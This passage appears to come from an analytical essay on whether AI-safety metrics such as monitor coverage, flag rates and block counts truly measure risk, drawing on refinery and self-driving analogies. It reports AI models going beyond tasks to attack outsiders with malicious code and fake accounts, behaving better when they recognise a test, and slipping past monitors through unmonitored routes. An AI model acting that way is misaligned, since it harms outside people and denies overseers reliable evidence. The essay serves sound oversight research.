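The other 468 get through. Of these, 50 never reach a monitor, 190 reach one that does not flag them, and 228 set off an alert that nobody acts on in time. Raising coverage from 95% to 100% would increase the share stopped from 53% to only 56%. Acting in time on 90% of the true alerts instead of 70% would increase it to 68%. A company that reports only coverage does not show readers that its slow response is the larger problem.

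This calculation also makes the generous assumption that harmful actions are as likely as harmless ones to reach a monitor. The formula requires the share of harmful actions that a monitor examines. The 95% on the dashboard is the share of all actions that a monitor examines, and nearly all of those actions are harmless.

Suppose instead that half of the harmful actions fall in the unmonitored part. The monitor then examines 500 of the 1,000, flags 400, and the company stops 280, or 28%. The dashboard still shows 95%. This would require harmful actions to be 19 times as common among unmonitored actions as among monitored ones. A difference that large is plausible because new or experimental systems can easily be the last to get monitoring, and agents may be more likely to go wrong there. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, the incidents behind the company's higher rating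 for misalignment risk all occurred in traffic that its monitors sampled at a rate of 0.2%. These incidents came from security tests with the usual safeguards removed, so they are weak evidence about where ordinary work goes wrong, but they do show that serious incidents can be concentrated in thinly monitored traffic.

Complete coverage removes this defeater. If a monitor examines every action, the company in the example stops 56% of the harmful ones wherever they occur. This is the strongest reason to value Anthropic's 100% figure. Complete coverage supports one of the three assumptions in extrapolation and, if the log is complete, the scoring inference. It doesn't establish how sensitive the monitor is, how fast the response is, or whether the result is good enough to act on.

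Sensitivity is harder to establish than coverage because evaluators have to know which actions were harmful, which usually means planting some themselves. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI use synthetic attacks, made-up transcripts of harmful things a misaligned AI might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag them. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it, and GovAI found no published figure for how many get through. In the example with 95% coverage, a filter that wrongly discarded a quarter of the true alerts would cut the share of harmful actions stopped from 53% to 40%.

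GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. With these numbers, an outsider could fill in most of the formula. GovAI adds that the synthetic attacks must resemble real ones, since otherwise the company has not measured its sensitivity to real attacks.

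The delay matters especially for the offline monitoring GovAI discusses, in which the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, an alert the next morning cannot stop it, so t is zero for that action even if reviewers answer every alert. Offline monitoring can still limit harm that builds up over days, such as when an agent slowly corrupts the results of an experiment. The manager's word "stop" is accurate only for this gradual harm, or for monitors that check an action before it runs.

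The manager could reply that a serious attack takes more than one action, so the company has several chances to catch it. Anthropic's risk report relies on a similar idea. In Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a model would have to think about a catastrophic plan so often that it would get caught at least once. The reply has some force, but the chances are rarely independent. If they were, a company with a 53% chance of stopping each of three necessary actions would have about a 90% chance of stopping at least one (1 − 0.468³). In practice, a monitor that does not recognise the first action as part of an attack may miss the second and third for the same reason, and the overall chance would then be little higher than 53%.

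### From the estimate to the decision

Even if the 53% estimate is correct, the manager cannot decide what to do from it alone. If agents attempt ten seriously harmful actions a year, about five get through. A company might accept five wrong refunds but not five deleted databases.

The decision also depends on how much protection human approval provides now. Removing it may sacrifice very little if the company's reviewers are as inattentive as the developers in Anthropic's dangerous-command study, but the same monitoring figures could support keeping it if the reviewers are careful.

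Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* treats what a score means and how people use it as incompatible concerns, so Cizek would keep this step out of the validity argument. The company would need to do the same work under either approach. Separating the two makes it easier to notice when someone defends a weak measurement by pointing out how much time it saves. Keeping them together, as Kane does, makes it harder to treat the decision as if it followed automatically from a careful study of the monitor.

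### Claims about AI systems and safety cases

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that someone wants to make about an AI system. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The first claim is about a criterion, which people can measure directly by giving the system those questions. The second is about a construct, and needs much more evidence because reasoning includes abilities that olympiad problems do not test.

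Their framework has three questions for any claim: whether it concerns a criterion or a construct, whether that is the property that was measured, and whether the evidence supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct. "A monitor examined 95% of logged actions in August" is easy to support. "Our oversight is effective" needs far more support because it concerns a construct that differs from the property measured. The size of the gap between what was measured and what is claimed then determines which of five types of validity need the most attention: content, criterion, construct, external or consequential.

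Salaudeen and colleagues designed the framework for people who already have a measurement and want to know what they may conclude from it, so it suits a company with years of logs. They point out that a benchmark too narrow to measure reasoning can still support a more modest claim. Kane's chain is better for tracing how a log entry turns into a decision, because it follows the order in which information gets lost. A missing agent and a slow reviewer both weaken the claim that oversight is effective, but they belong to different inferences and need different repairs.

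The validity argument is also closely related to the safety case, which comes from engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its writers divide a main claim, such as "this reactor is safe to operate", into smaller claims until they can support each one with tests or calculations. The nuclear and rail industries have used safety cases for decades.

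A validity argument is about a number and how people use it, whereas a safety case is about the system. A safety case for office agents might cite monitoring coverage, limits on what the agents can access and tests of their behaviour, and each number it cites needs its own validity argument. If the coverage figure turned out to be meaningless, the manager's reasoning would fail because it rests on coverage alone. The safety case might still hold if the agents had no access to anything dangerous.

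monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six claims about a developer's monitoring that independent evaluators should test from inside the company. One is that monitors cover every internal deployment. Another is that they would detect a model running inside the company outside its controls, and a third is that the monitors themselves are trusted, which is a real question when developers build them from their own models. Making coverage and detection separate claims prevents a company from using a good result on the first as proof of the second. The proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking. Even if all six claims held, a company would have shown that it would notice and disclose a serious incident, and would still need evidence that it could stop one.

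### Arguments written to fit a conclusion

A company that has already decided to remove human approval can hire someone to write a validity argument supporting that decision. The writer chooses the claim, the inferences and the evidence, and can leave out an awkward assumption. The argument may look more rigorous than a one-line assurance without being any more trustworthy.

This has happened with safety cases. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. An official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had treated the work largely as paperwork.

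Mowshowitz makes a milder complaint about Anthropic's risk report, which argues through a series of numbered claims that the risk from misaligned models is low. At several points the report concedes a version of an objection Mowshowitz would raise, then reaches the same conclusion as before. Mowshowitz also doubts the claim that the report's list of eight ways things could go wrong is sufficient. Anthropic knew the list when it designed its defences, so good defences against those eight are weak evidence that they would work against a ninth. There is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't only looking for a convenient answer, since it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" even though, according to the commentary on the report, it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

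The usual reply to the criticism is that a written chain with named defeaters gives opponents something definite to challenge. "Our log includes every agent" is easier to refute than "Our agents are well supervised" because one missing agent is enough. The company can make itself still easier to challenge by writing down in advance what it will do if a defeater turns up, such as restoring human approval if testers find more than 1% of agent activity missing from the log.

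As paraphrased in Mowshowitz's review, one argument in the risk report is that Anthropic would notice if its models often misbehaved, because it monitors transcripts. Mowshowitz answers with a counterexample. In one of Anthropic's own evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This weakens the claim that Anthropic would notice frequent misbehavior, though it does not prove that the monitoring would miss a catastrophe. Anthropic can now be expected to answer the counterexample.

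Kane accepts that people who build a test naturally favour their own argument while developing it, as long as a more critical appraisal follows. Outsiders have difficulty making that appraisal of an AI company's argument. Anthropic says it will give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and that the evaluators will monitor metrics such as coverage. Until then, outsiders can challenge only what the company publishes. The public version of the August risk report omits the monitoring system's specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents most readers from judging the defeaters that matter most to the claim.

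## How a metric comes apart from the risk it stands for

Nobody can check every assumption behind a metric, even with full access to a company's records, so it helps to know how metrics usually fail. Messick's two threats to validity are construct underrepresentation, in which a metric leaves out an important part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, in which the metric changes for reasons unrelated to the construct. Metrics can also fail through reactivity, in which measuring people, organisations or models changes them.

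A crude model helps to keep these mechanisms apart:

Risk = A + B

Metric = A + Z

Here A is the part of the risk that the metric measures, B is the part it leaves out, and Z is everything else that affects the metric. Underrepresentation is a problem when B is large, and irrelevant variance when Z varies a lot. Reactivity means that using the metric changes A, B or Z.

For the manager's count of blocked actions, A is the set of forbidden requests that reach the gateway, B includes the customer details that leave in calendar invitations, and Z includes the agents' workload. The count misses B and varies with Z even if nobody ever looks at it. Reactivity occurs if the manager starts paying engineers a bonus for low counts and one of them quietly loosens a rule to earn it.

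### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which caught fire and exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the accident killed 15 people and injured 180.

BP watched its injury rate closely. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told BP's chief executive for refining and marketing that the recordable injury rate was the "best ever". Yet leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By August 2004 the refinery accounted for over 90% of that year's losses from process accidents across BP's refineries. BP's senior refining executives considered stepping in, but one of their vice-presidents told investigators they held back because the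 injury rate had improved.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, distinguished two kinds of safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and equipment failures, which can lead to fires and explosions. The Panel accepted that BP had significantly improved personal safety. But BP mistakenly took its better injury rate as a sign that process safety was also acceptable, when the risk of a process accident was growing.

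A refinery's injury rate can fall while its risk of a major explosion rises. American companies calculate the recordable injury rate as injuries × 200,000 / hours worked. An imaginary refinery whose staff work 4 million hours a year and suffer 40 injuries has a rate of 2.0. A campaign about ladders and seat belts halves the injuries, so the rate drops to 1.0. Over the same period, corrosion doubles the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25. The chance of a year without an explosion has only fallen from 98% to 96%, so the managers will most likely see the injury rate halve and no explosion, even though the risk of one has doubled.

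The belief that small accidents track large ones dates back at least to 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Small accidents are a reasonable guide to large ones when they share a cause. For example, someone who slips on an oily stair may get a bruise or a broken neck, and cleaning the stair prevents both. But it doesn't prevent accidents with other causes, such as a corroded pipe.

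A company can therefore measure the risk of a rare disaster before one happens. Leaks share causes with explosions, and Texas City had hundreds of leaks a year, enough to chart. The Chemical Safety Board observed that BP tracked this number but did not manage it. A company that runs AI agents can likewise choose which events to count. If most of its recorded incidents are wrong refunds, the total will mainly reflect how well the agents handle refunds. A count of agents that obtained passwords they did not need would probably be a better indicator of the chance of a deleted database, although such events may never harm a customer.

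People at the refinery had noticed the gap. In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". The consultants suggested that managers paid more attention to individual safety because it counted for or against them immediately, whereas the results of poor maintenance might not appear until someone else was in charge.

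Relying on injury rates also distorted the regulator's priorities. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the Board criticized OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, for focusing inspections on sites with high injury rates while failing to enforce its own process safety standard at plants like this one. Under that policy, a refinery could reduce its chance of inspection by preventing falls, regardless of the condition of its pipes.

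### Disengagements of self-driving cars

In 2014, California began requiring companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their "disengagements" each year. The rule defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Journalists soon used the reports to rank companies by how far their cars drove between disengagements.

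The ranking depends heavily on where the cars drive. A car might disengage once every 1,000 miles on motorways and once every 100 miles on city streets. If it drives 9,000 motorway miles and 1,000 city miles, it will have about 19 disengagements, or 1.9 per 1,000 miles. With 5,000 miles of each, the same car will have about 55, or 5.5 per 1,000 miles. A company could almost triple its disengagement rate by doing more of its testing in the city, where driving is harder.

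How often a test driver takes over from a self-driving car also depends on the driver. When a cyclist wobbles, a cautious driver takes over immediately, while a bolder one waits to see whether the car slows down. The cautious driver makes the test safer but the car's disengagement rate worse. Kyle Vogt, a founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that drivers often take over out of caution or courtesy to other road users. He is right, although Cruise had an obvious interest in playing down the metric.

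The disengagement rate also depends on which takeovers a company reports. Google's first report covered September 2014 to November 2015 and listed 341 disengagements over 424,331 miles, or 0.8 per 1,000 miles. Google explained that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year and that it considered the vast majority of these takeovers routine. Leaving them out was consistent with the rule, which asked only about failures and safety, but someone at Google had to decide which takeovers safety had required. If Google had judged that 5,000 qualified, its rate would have been about 12 per 1,000 miles, with no change to the cars.

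Disengagements are still useful for comparing successive versions of a car. If an engineer tests each version on the same streets, with drivers under the same instructions, Z stays roughly constant and the engineer can learn a good deal from a falling rate. Comparing rates between companies can mislead because their streets and driver instructions differ as well as their cars.

In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement report with reports on failures of the driving system, and adding reports on cars that stop and get stuck in the road. The number of system failures should depend less on how cautious the driver is than the number of takeovers does. It would still depend on the route, because a car on an empty motorway has fewer chances to fail, so the miles driven on each type of road would matter as much as before.

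Disengagement counts also understate risk. If a car heads for a cyclist while its driver is looking at a phone, there may be no takeover to report. Adjusting the figures for routes and drivers would not add this case to the count.

### Goodhart's law

Metrics can also change what people do. At Texas City, managers set a target of closing 90% of the action items from process safety work, such as repairs that an investigation had recommended. The closure rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager said the rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003.

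The bonus had affected the closure rate, but it may have persuaded people to repair dangerous equipment or only to mark items as closed, and a rate of 95% is compatible with either. The consultants did warn of a "check the box" mentality at the site. To find out which had happened, someone would have had to inspect the equipment for a sample of closed items.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the warning that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The examples below apply them to AI agents.

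Regressional Goodhart happens because choosing the highest score also chooses good luck. Let an agent's safety score m be its true safety s plus random noise n. If both are normally distributed and independent, and the noise averages zero, the expected true safety of an agent with score m is

E(s | m) = μ + [σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₙ²)] × (m − μ)

where μ is the average safety of all the agents, and σₛ² and σₙ² are the variances of safety and noise. When the two variances are equal, an agent that scores 10 points above average is only 5 points better on average. A company that tests twenty versions and releases the top scorer should expect to be a little disappointed.

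In the extremal form, a relationship between the metric and the risk that holds over the ordinary range fails at extreme values. Agents with two blocked actions per 1,000 may well behave better than agents with ten. An agent with none could be exceptionally obedient, or it could be refusing most of its work or using a route that no control covers.

Causal Goodhart happens when people try to improve an outcome by changing a metric that does not cause it. Reviewers who read requests carefully take longer, so review time is a sign of care. A company might then lock the "approve" button for thirty seconds. Review times go up because everyone has to wait, but the reviewers who used to click without reading still do.

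Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with aims of their own who knows how the metric works. A team whose bonus depends on reporting few incidents can file them under "maintenance". Texas City's 2005 business plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk at the site. A laboratory could try to manipulate its training loss if a regulator set a limit on it.

Not all of these forms involve reactivity. In the regressional case, neither the agents nor the test changes. The error comes from selecting on a noisy score, so averaging over more test runs reduces it. More runs will not help when a team files incidents under the wrong name, because the team will do so every time.

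### Models that recognise a test

Like people under inspection, AI models can behave better than usual when they detect that they are being evaluated. This makes one of the most encouraging results of 2026 hard to interpret.

In July of that year, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states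 that no real-world harm resulted.

To find out how common this behaviour was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the model had a hacking challenge with a specified target and a summary of its failed attempts so far. The researchers recorded whether it went on to attack an outsider, such as the maintainer of a piece of free software. These are the results for Mythos 5 and later Claude models:

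| Model | Runs | Share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |

Anthropic may have fixed the problem, but Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the fall to better alignment. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use, and the newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test by both of the study's measures. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

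How much could recognition explain? Let r be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, a its attack rate in those runs, and b its attack rate in the others. The measured rate is then

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

A company mostly wants to know b. Assume that a model never attacks when it recognises a test, so that a is zero. For Mythos 5, with r at 2%, b comes out at about 61%, close to the measured rate. For a newer model with a measured rate of 0.3%, the answer depends on r:

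| Share of runs in which the model recognises the test | Attack rate in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 99.5% | 60% |

Test recognition could explain the whole fall in the score only if the model recognised almost every test, which is somewhat reassuring. But if a model recognised nine tests in ten and behaved safely whenever it did, it would be ten times as dangerous as its score suggested in situations it didn't recognise as tests.

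The calculation may also make the newer models look safer than they are. A model might become suspicious when it notices a tempting target, because the target looks like bait. The runs without suspicion would then include many in which the model never noticed an opportunity, so a low attack rate in those runs would be expected. The calculation also misses any suspicion that a model doesn't put into words. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats stated awareness as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests.

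The models' reasons for holding back are better evidence. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. This difference favours the view that conduct really improved, but it isn't decisive, because a model that suspects its alignment is being tested might also cite harm or the limits of the task.

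The reasons models gave also show why a low attack rate needs careful interpretation even without recognition. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in 500 runs, but it too mainly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have delivered one. If the metric is supposed to measure a model's willingness to attack, skill at hacking is part of Z in the crude model.

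Recognizing a simulation can also raise the measured attack rate. In 89% of runs, the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labeled the results of its tool calls as fabricated. The model attacked in 32% of runs, but this may be partly due to its treating the scenario as one with no real victims. The researchers still count these attacks as violations because the instructions did not permit them even in a simulation.

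Evaluators also cannot avoid the problem by asking a model what it thinks of an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident with 16 corrections to the model's notes, which made clear in various ways that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed with an instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

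### Separating better conduct from recognition

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' behaviour. To settle this, evaluators need to vary how strongly a model suspects it is being tested while keeping the model and the task the same, because more runs of the same evaluation will not resolve it.

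The easiest version is to tell Mythos 5 at the start that it is in an alignment test. If its attack rate stayed near 60%, recognizing the test would be a poor explanation on its own for the newer models' lower rate, assuming they respond to recognition as Mythos 5 does. If the rate dropped to almost zero, recognition could explain much of the difference, but this would not prove that it did.

Removing a newer model's suspicion is the harder and more useful experiment. Researchers can make the scenario more realistic. With access to the model's internal workings, they can also weaken the signals associated with test awareness. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this kind of intervention changed safety-relevant behaviour, so the effect exists in at least some models. If Opus 5.5 still never attacked after its suspicion was removed, that would be good evidence of better conduct.

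Such interventions have their own validity problem, because they may change more than the model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that there are several kinds of test awareness, which affect behaviour differently. An intervention that suppresses awareness by 80% overall could leave the kind that matters untouched, so an evaluator would have to check which thoughts it had removed.

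It also helps to measure how easily models can distinguish a test from real use before relying on it. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest.

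That last finding makes safety scores harder to compare over time. If each generation of models is better at recognizing tests, scores on a fixed test will tend to improve even when behavior outside the test stays the same. The effect is largest in comparisons between old and new models, which developers and regulators most want to make.

Records of real work, such as the coding sessions Zhang searched, avoid the artificial setting of a test, but serious attacks may be too rare in them to measure. Sometimes an evaluator cannot honestly give a score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

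### Finding the mechanism before choosing the repair

Researchers can use the same kind of experiment to separate the mechanisms for other metrics, by changing one factor, holding the rest as constant as possible, and seeing what else changes.

| Mechanism | What to change | Result that reveals it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct underrepresentation | Make a serious harm more likely in a test copy of the system, for example by opening a new route for data to leave | The metric stays the same | Measure the missing part separately |
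| Construct-irrelevant variance | Keep the agents the same but change their workload, tasks or reporting rules | The metric moves | Standardise the conditions or adjust for them |
| Reactivity | Keep the task the same but change whether those measured think the result matters | Their behaviour or their reporting changes | Reduce the stakes, remove the cues, or compare with a measure they do not know about |

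Fixing the wrong problem with a metric can make it look more scientific without making it more useful. The injury rate at Texas City already had a sensible denominator, hours worked, which removed irrelevant variance caused by the size of the workforce. But no denominator could have made the rate reflect the corroded pipes.

Fixing one flaw in a metric can also make another worse. California could make disengagement rates more comparable by sending every company's cars around the same published route. Differences between routes would no longer distort the ranking, but each company would have a strong reason to perfect its cars on those particular streets. Keeping the route secret until the day, or changing it each year, would weaken that incentive but make the results somewhat less comparable. When people have learned to game a metric thoroughly, an organisation may have to retire it.

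An easy first check for the manager with 900 blocks is to rerun a few hundred of last month's tasks in a sandbox, using this month's agents and last month's rules. If the agents trigger as many blocks as before, the fall in the live count probably came from a change in the workload or the rules. If they trigger fewer, the agents have changed, and someone should read what they did instead. They may have followed the policy, or they may have found a way around the block, such as sending a calendar invitation.

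## Monitor flags, blocked actions and reasoning logs

The 900 blocked actions on the manager's dashboard include both harmful actions that the control was right to stop and harmless ones that it stopped by mistake. Since nearly everything an agent does is harmless, the mistakes can easily outnumber the correct blocks, and the total then depends more on the monitor's errors than on the agents' conduct.

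### The flag-rate equation

Suppose a monitor examines every action that a company's agents take. Let p be the share of actions that are harmful, s the monitor's sensitivity (the share of harmful actions that it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions that it flags). The share of all actions that it flags is then

a = p × s + (1 − p) × f

The first term is the true alerts and the second is the false alarms. If the company blocks everything the monitor flags, a is also the block rate.

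Here are two imaginary months with a million actions each and a sensitivity of 90% in both:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1,000 (0.1%) | 2,000 (0.2%) |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.8% |
| True alerts | 900 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 7,984 |
| Total flags | 10,890 | 9,784 |
| Share of flags that are true | 8% | 18% |
| Harmful actions missed | 100 | 200 |

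Flags fell by a tenth, like the blocks on the manager's dashboard, but the agents attempted twice as much harm and twice as much got through. The manager's inference from the drop from 1,000 blocks to 900 therefore fails even if the workload stayed the same and every action reached the control. An engineer only has to fix a rule that used to stop harmless file transfers for this to happen.

The false-positive rate matters so much because it applies to 999,000 actions, while the sensitivity applies to only 1,000. The doubling of harm alone would have added 890 flags, while the lower false-positive rate alone would have removed 1,998.

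A company that has measured s and f can work back to p, but the flag rate alone fits almost any amount of harm. Each of these combinations produces about 10,890 flags per million actions:

| Share of actions that are harmful | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 1.089% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 100 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.191% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.094% | 40,000 |

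In the worst case, s and f are equal, so the equation reduces to a = s and no longer depends on p. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of Anthropic's auto mode in which the two rates were nearly equal. The test used 128 scenarios based on routine jobs, such as cleaning up old branches of code, and varied how precisely the user described the task and how much damage a mistake could do. The classifier stopped 27 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (19%) and 22 of the 111 harmless ones (20%). On tasks like these, the block rate would stay near 20% however many of the agent's actions were harmful. The scenarios were much riskier than ordinary work, and another language model did most of the labelling, so the figures are weak evidence about auto mode in daily use.

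### Error rates of real monitors

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives much better results for the same product and shows how tuning changes the count. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. On a separate set of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, it missed 6.6%. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the first flags, cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

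If one action in a thousand were harmful, the change would cut flags per million actions by 94%, from about 85,800 to about 4,800, and raise the number of harmful actions missed from 66 to 170. Anthropic may well have made the right choice, because people stop reading alerts that are nearly always wrong. But anyone who tracked only the number of blocks would think the agents had improved greatly, when they had not changed. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

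Few operators have compared their flags with later outcomes. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) did so for 13 automatic checks on an agent that builds interactive pages at users' request. A build counted as broken if an AI judge rejected it or a user complained. Only two of the 13 checks clearly distinguished broken builds from working ones. The better of the two flagged 27% of broken builds and 5% of working ones, so if one build in ten were broken, most of its flags would be false alarms.

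Some of the other checks had uninformative flag rates. One flagged 349 of 350 builds. Another, designed to detect blank screens, never flagged any, even among 90 builds that people had labelled as blank. A manager who saw zero blank screens on a dashboard could easily have concluded that there was no problem.

### A prevention rate with the wrong denominator

A prevention rate is the share of violations that a system stops. False alarms do not affect it, but calculating it requires knowing how many violations there were.

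*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes software that tracks data passed between agents and intervenes when a transfer breaks a policy, for instance when an agent sends European customers' personal details to an American server. Pathak and Jain tested it on five agents that process orders for an online shop. In each of ten runs, they planted 25 violations among 500 operations. The software stopped 98.3% of the planted violations and wrongly interfered with 0.9% of the legitimate operations.

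This is good evidence that the software stops nearly all violations of the four types in the test. Pathak and Jain acknowledge they do not know how well it would work against agents that adapt to it. The test's 5% violation rate also makes the alerts look more reliable than they would be if violations were rarer. At that rate, about 85% of the software's interventions are correct. If only one operation in a thousand were a violation, about 10% would be correct at the same error rates.

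The second result is harder to accept. Over 48 hours, the researchers collected 12,000 traces (records of agents' work) with no planted violations. They report that the software prevented 99.7% of violations, which they call the production-representative figure, and that the remaining 0.3% was about 37 violations.

But 37 is 0.3% of 12,000, which is the number of traces. For 37 to be 0.3% of the violations, there would have to have been roughly 12,000 violations, about one for every trace. The denominator is almost certainly all the traces, including those in which nothing went wrong. The true prevention rate then depends on how many violations occurred, which the paper does not give:

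| Violations in the 12,000 traces | Violations stopped | Prevention rate |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 63 | 63% |
| 600 | 563 | 94% |
| 12,000 | 11,963 | 99.7% |

With 37 violations, software that did nothing would have scored 99.7%.

The count of 37 misses is also a minimum, because the paper describes no independent check of the traces that might have found others. It sorts the 37 into cases where the software acted too late, cases where its classification of data as personal was uncertain, and cases where its record of the data's path was incomplete. All of these would appear in the software's own logs, but a violation that it classified as harmless with high confidence would not.

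Another of the paper's tests raises the same doubt. If 0.1% of at most 10,000 operations contained violations, there would be about ten violations, and missing one would lower the prevention rate to 90%, yet the paper reports 99.92%. Its result on planted violations is therefore the one to rely on, even though it is lower.

### What a block rate can support

Cursor, which makes programming software, has published figures for Auto-review, a classifier that examines risky actions before they run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

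These figures are useful for anyone deciding whether the tool will disrupt their work. A team that starts 1,000 chats a week should expect about 70 to be interrupted, which supports Cursor's claim that the classifier rarely bothers people.

The figures do not show how much harm the classifier prevents. A perfect classifier would block 4% of the actions it examined if 4% of them were harmful. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 3.9% false-positive rate would also block about 4% if only 0.1% were harmful, but only about 2% of those blocks would be correct.

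The fall from 40% to 4% is also not a like-for-like comparison. The 40% is a share of all actions in those organisations, while the 4% is a share of the actions that reach the classifier, which Gomes and McPeak describe as a small share of the total. If a tenth of all actions reached the classifier, it would block 0.4% of the total. Such a large drop surely removed many false alarms, but it could also have let more harmful actions through. Cursor could probably check whether it did, because it built a test set of 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work and added artificial dangerous cases. Gomes and McPeak do not report how many mistakes the classifier made on either the labelled examples or the artificial cases.

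Anthropic, which does publish error rates, has also treated a block rate as evidence of protection. When it announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it said that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a denial by the auto-mode classifier, and called this "evidence it's doing real work". If errors are independent, the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic had reported earlier would give a session with 26 harmless tool calls a 10% chance of at least one denial (1 − 0.996²⁶). False positives alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure.

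### Mediation coverage and success against attacks

The equation assumes that the monitor examines every action. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and it is easy to confuse with a successful defence. Tallam distinguishes mediation, where the tooling evaluates what an agent is doing, from enforcement, where it changes what happens. Tallam wants mediation even at points where the tooling never intervenes, because a later decision may depend on information collected there. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from emailing outsiders after it has read a confidential file.

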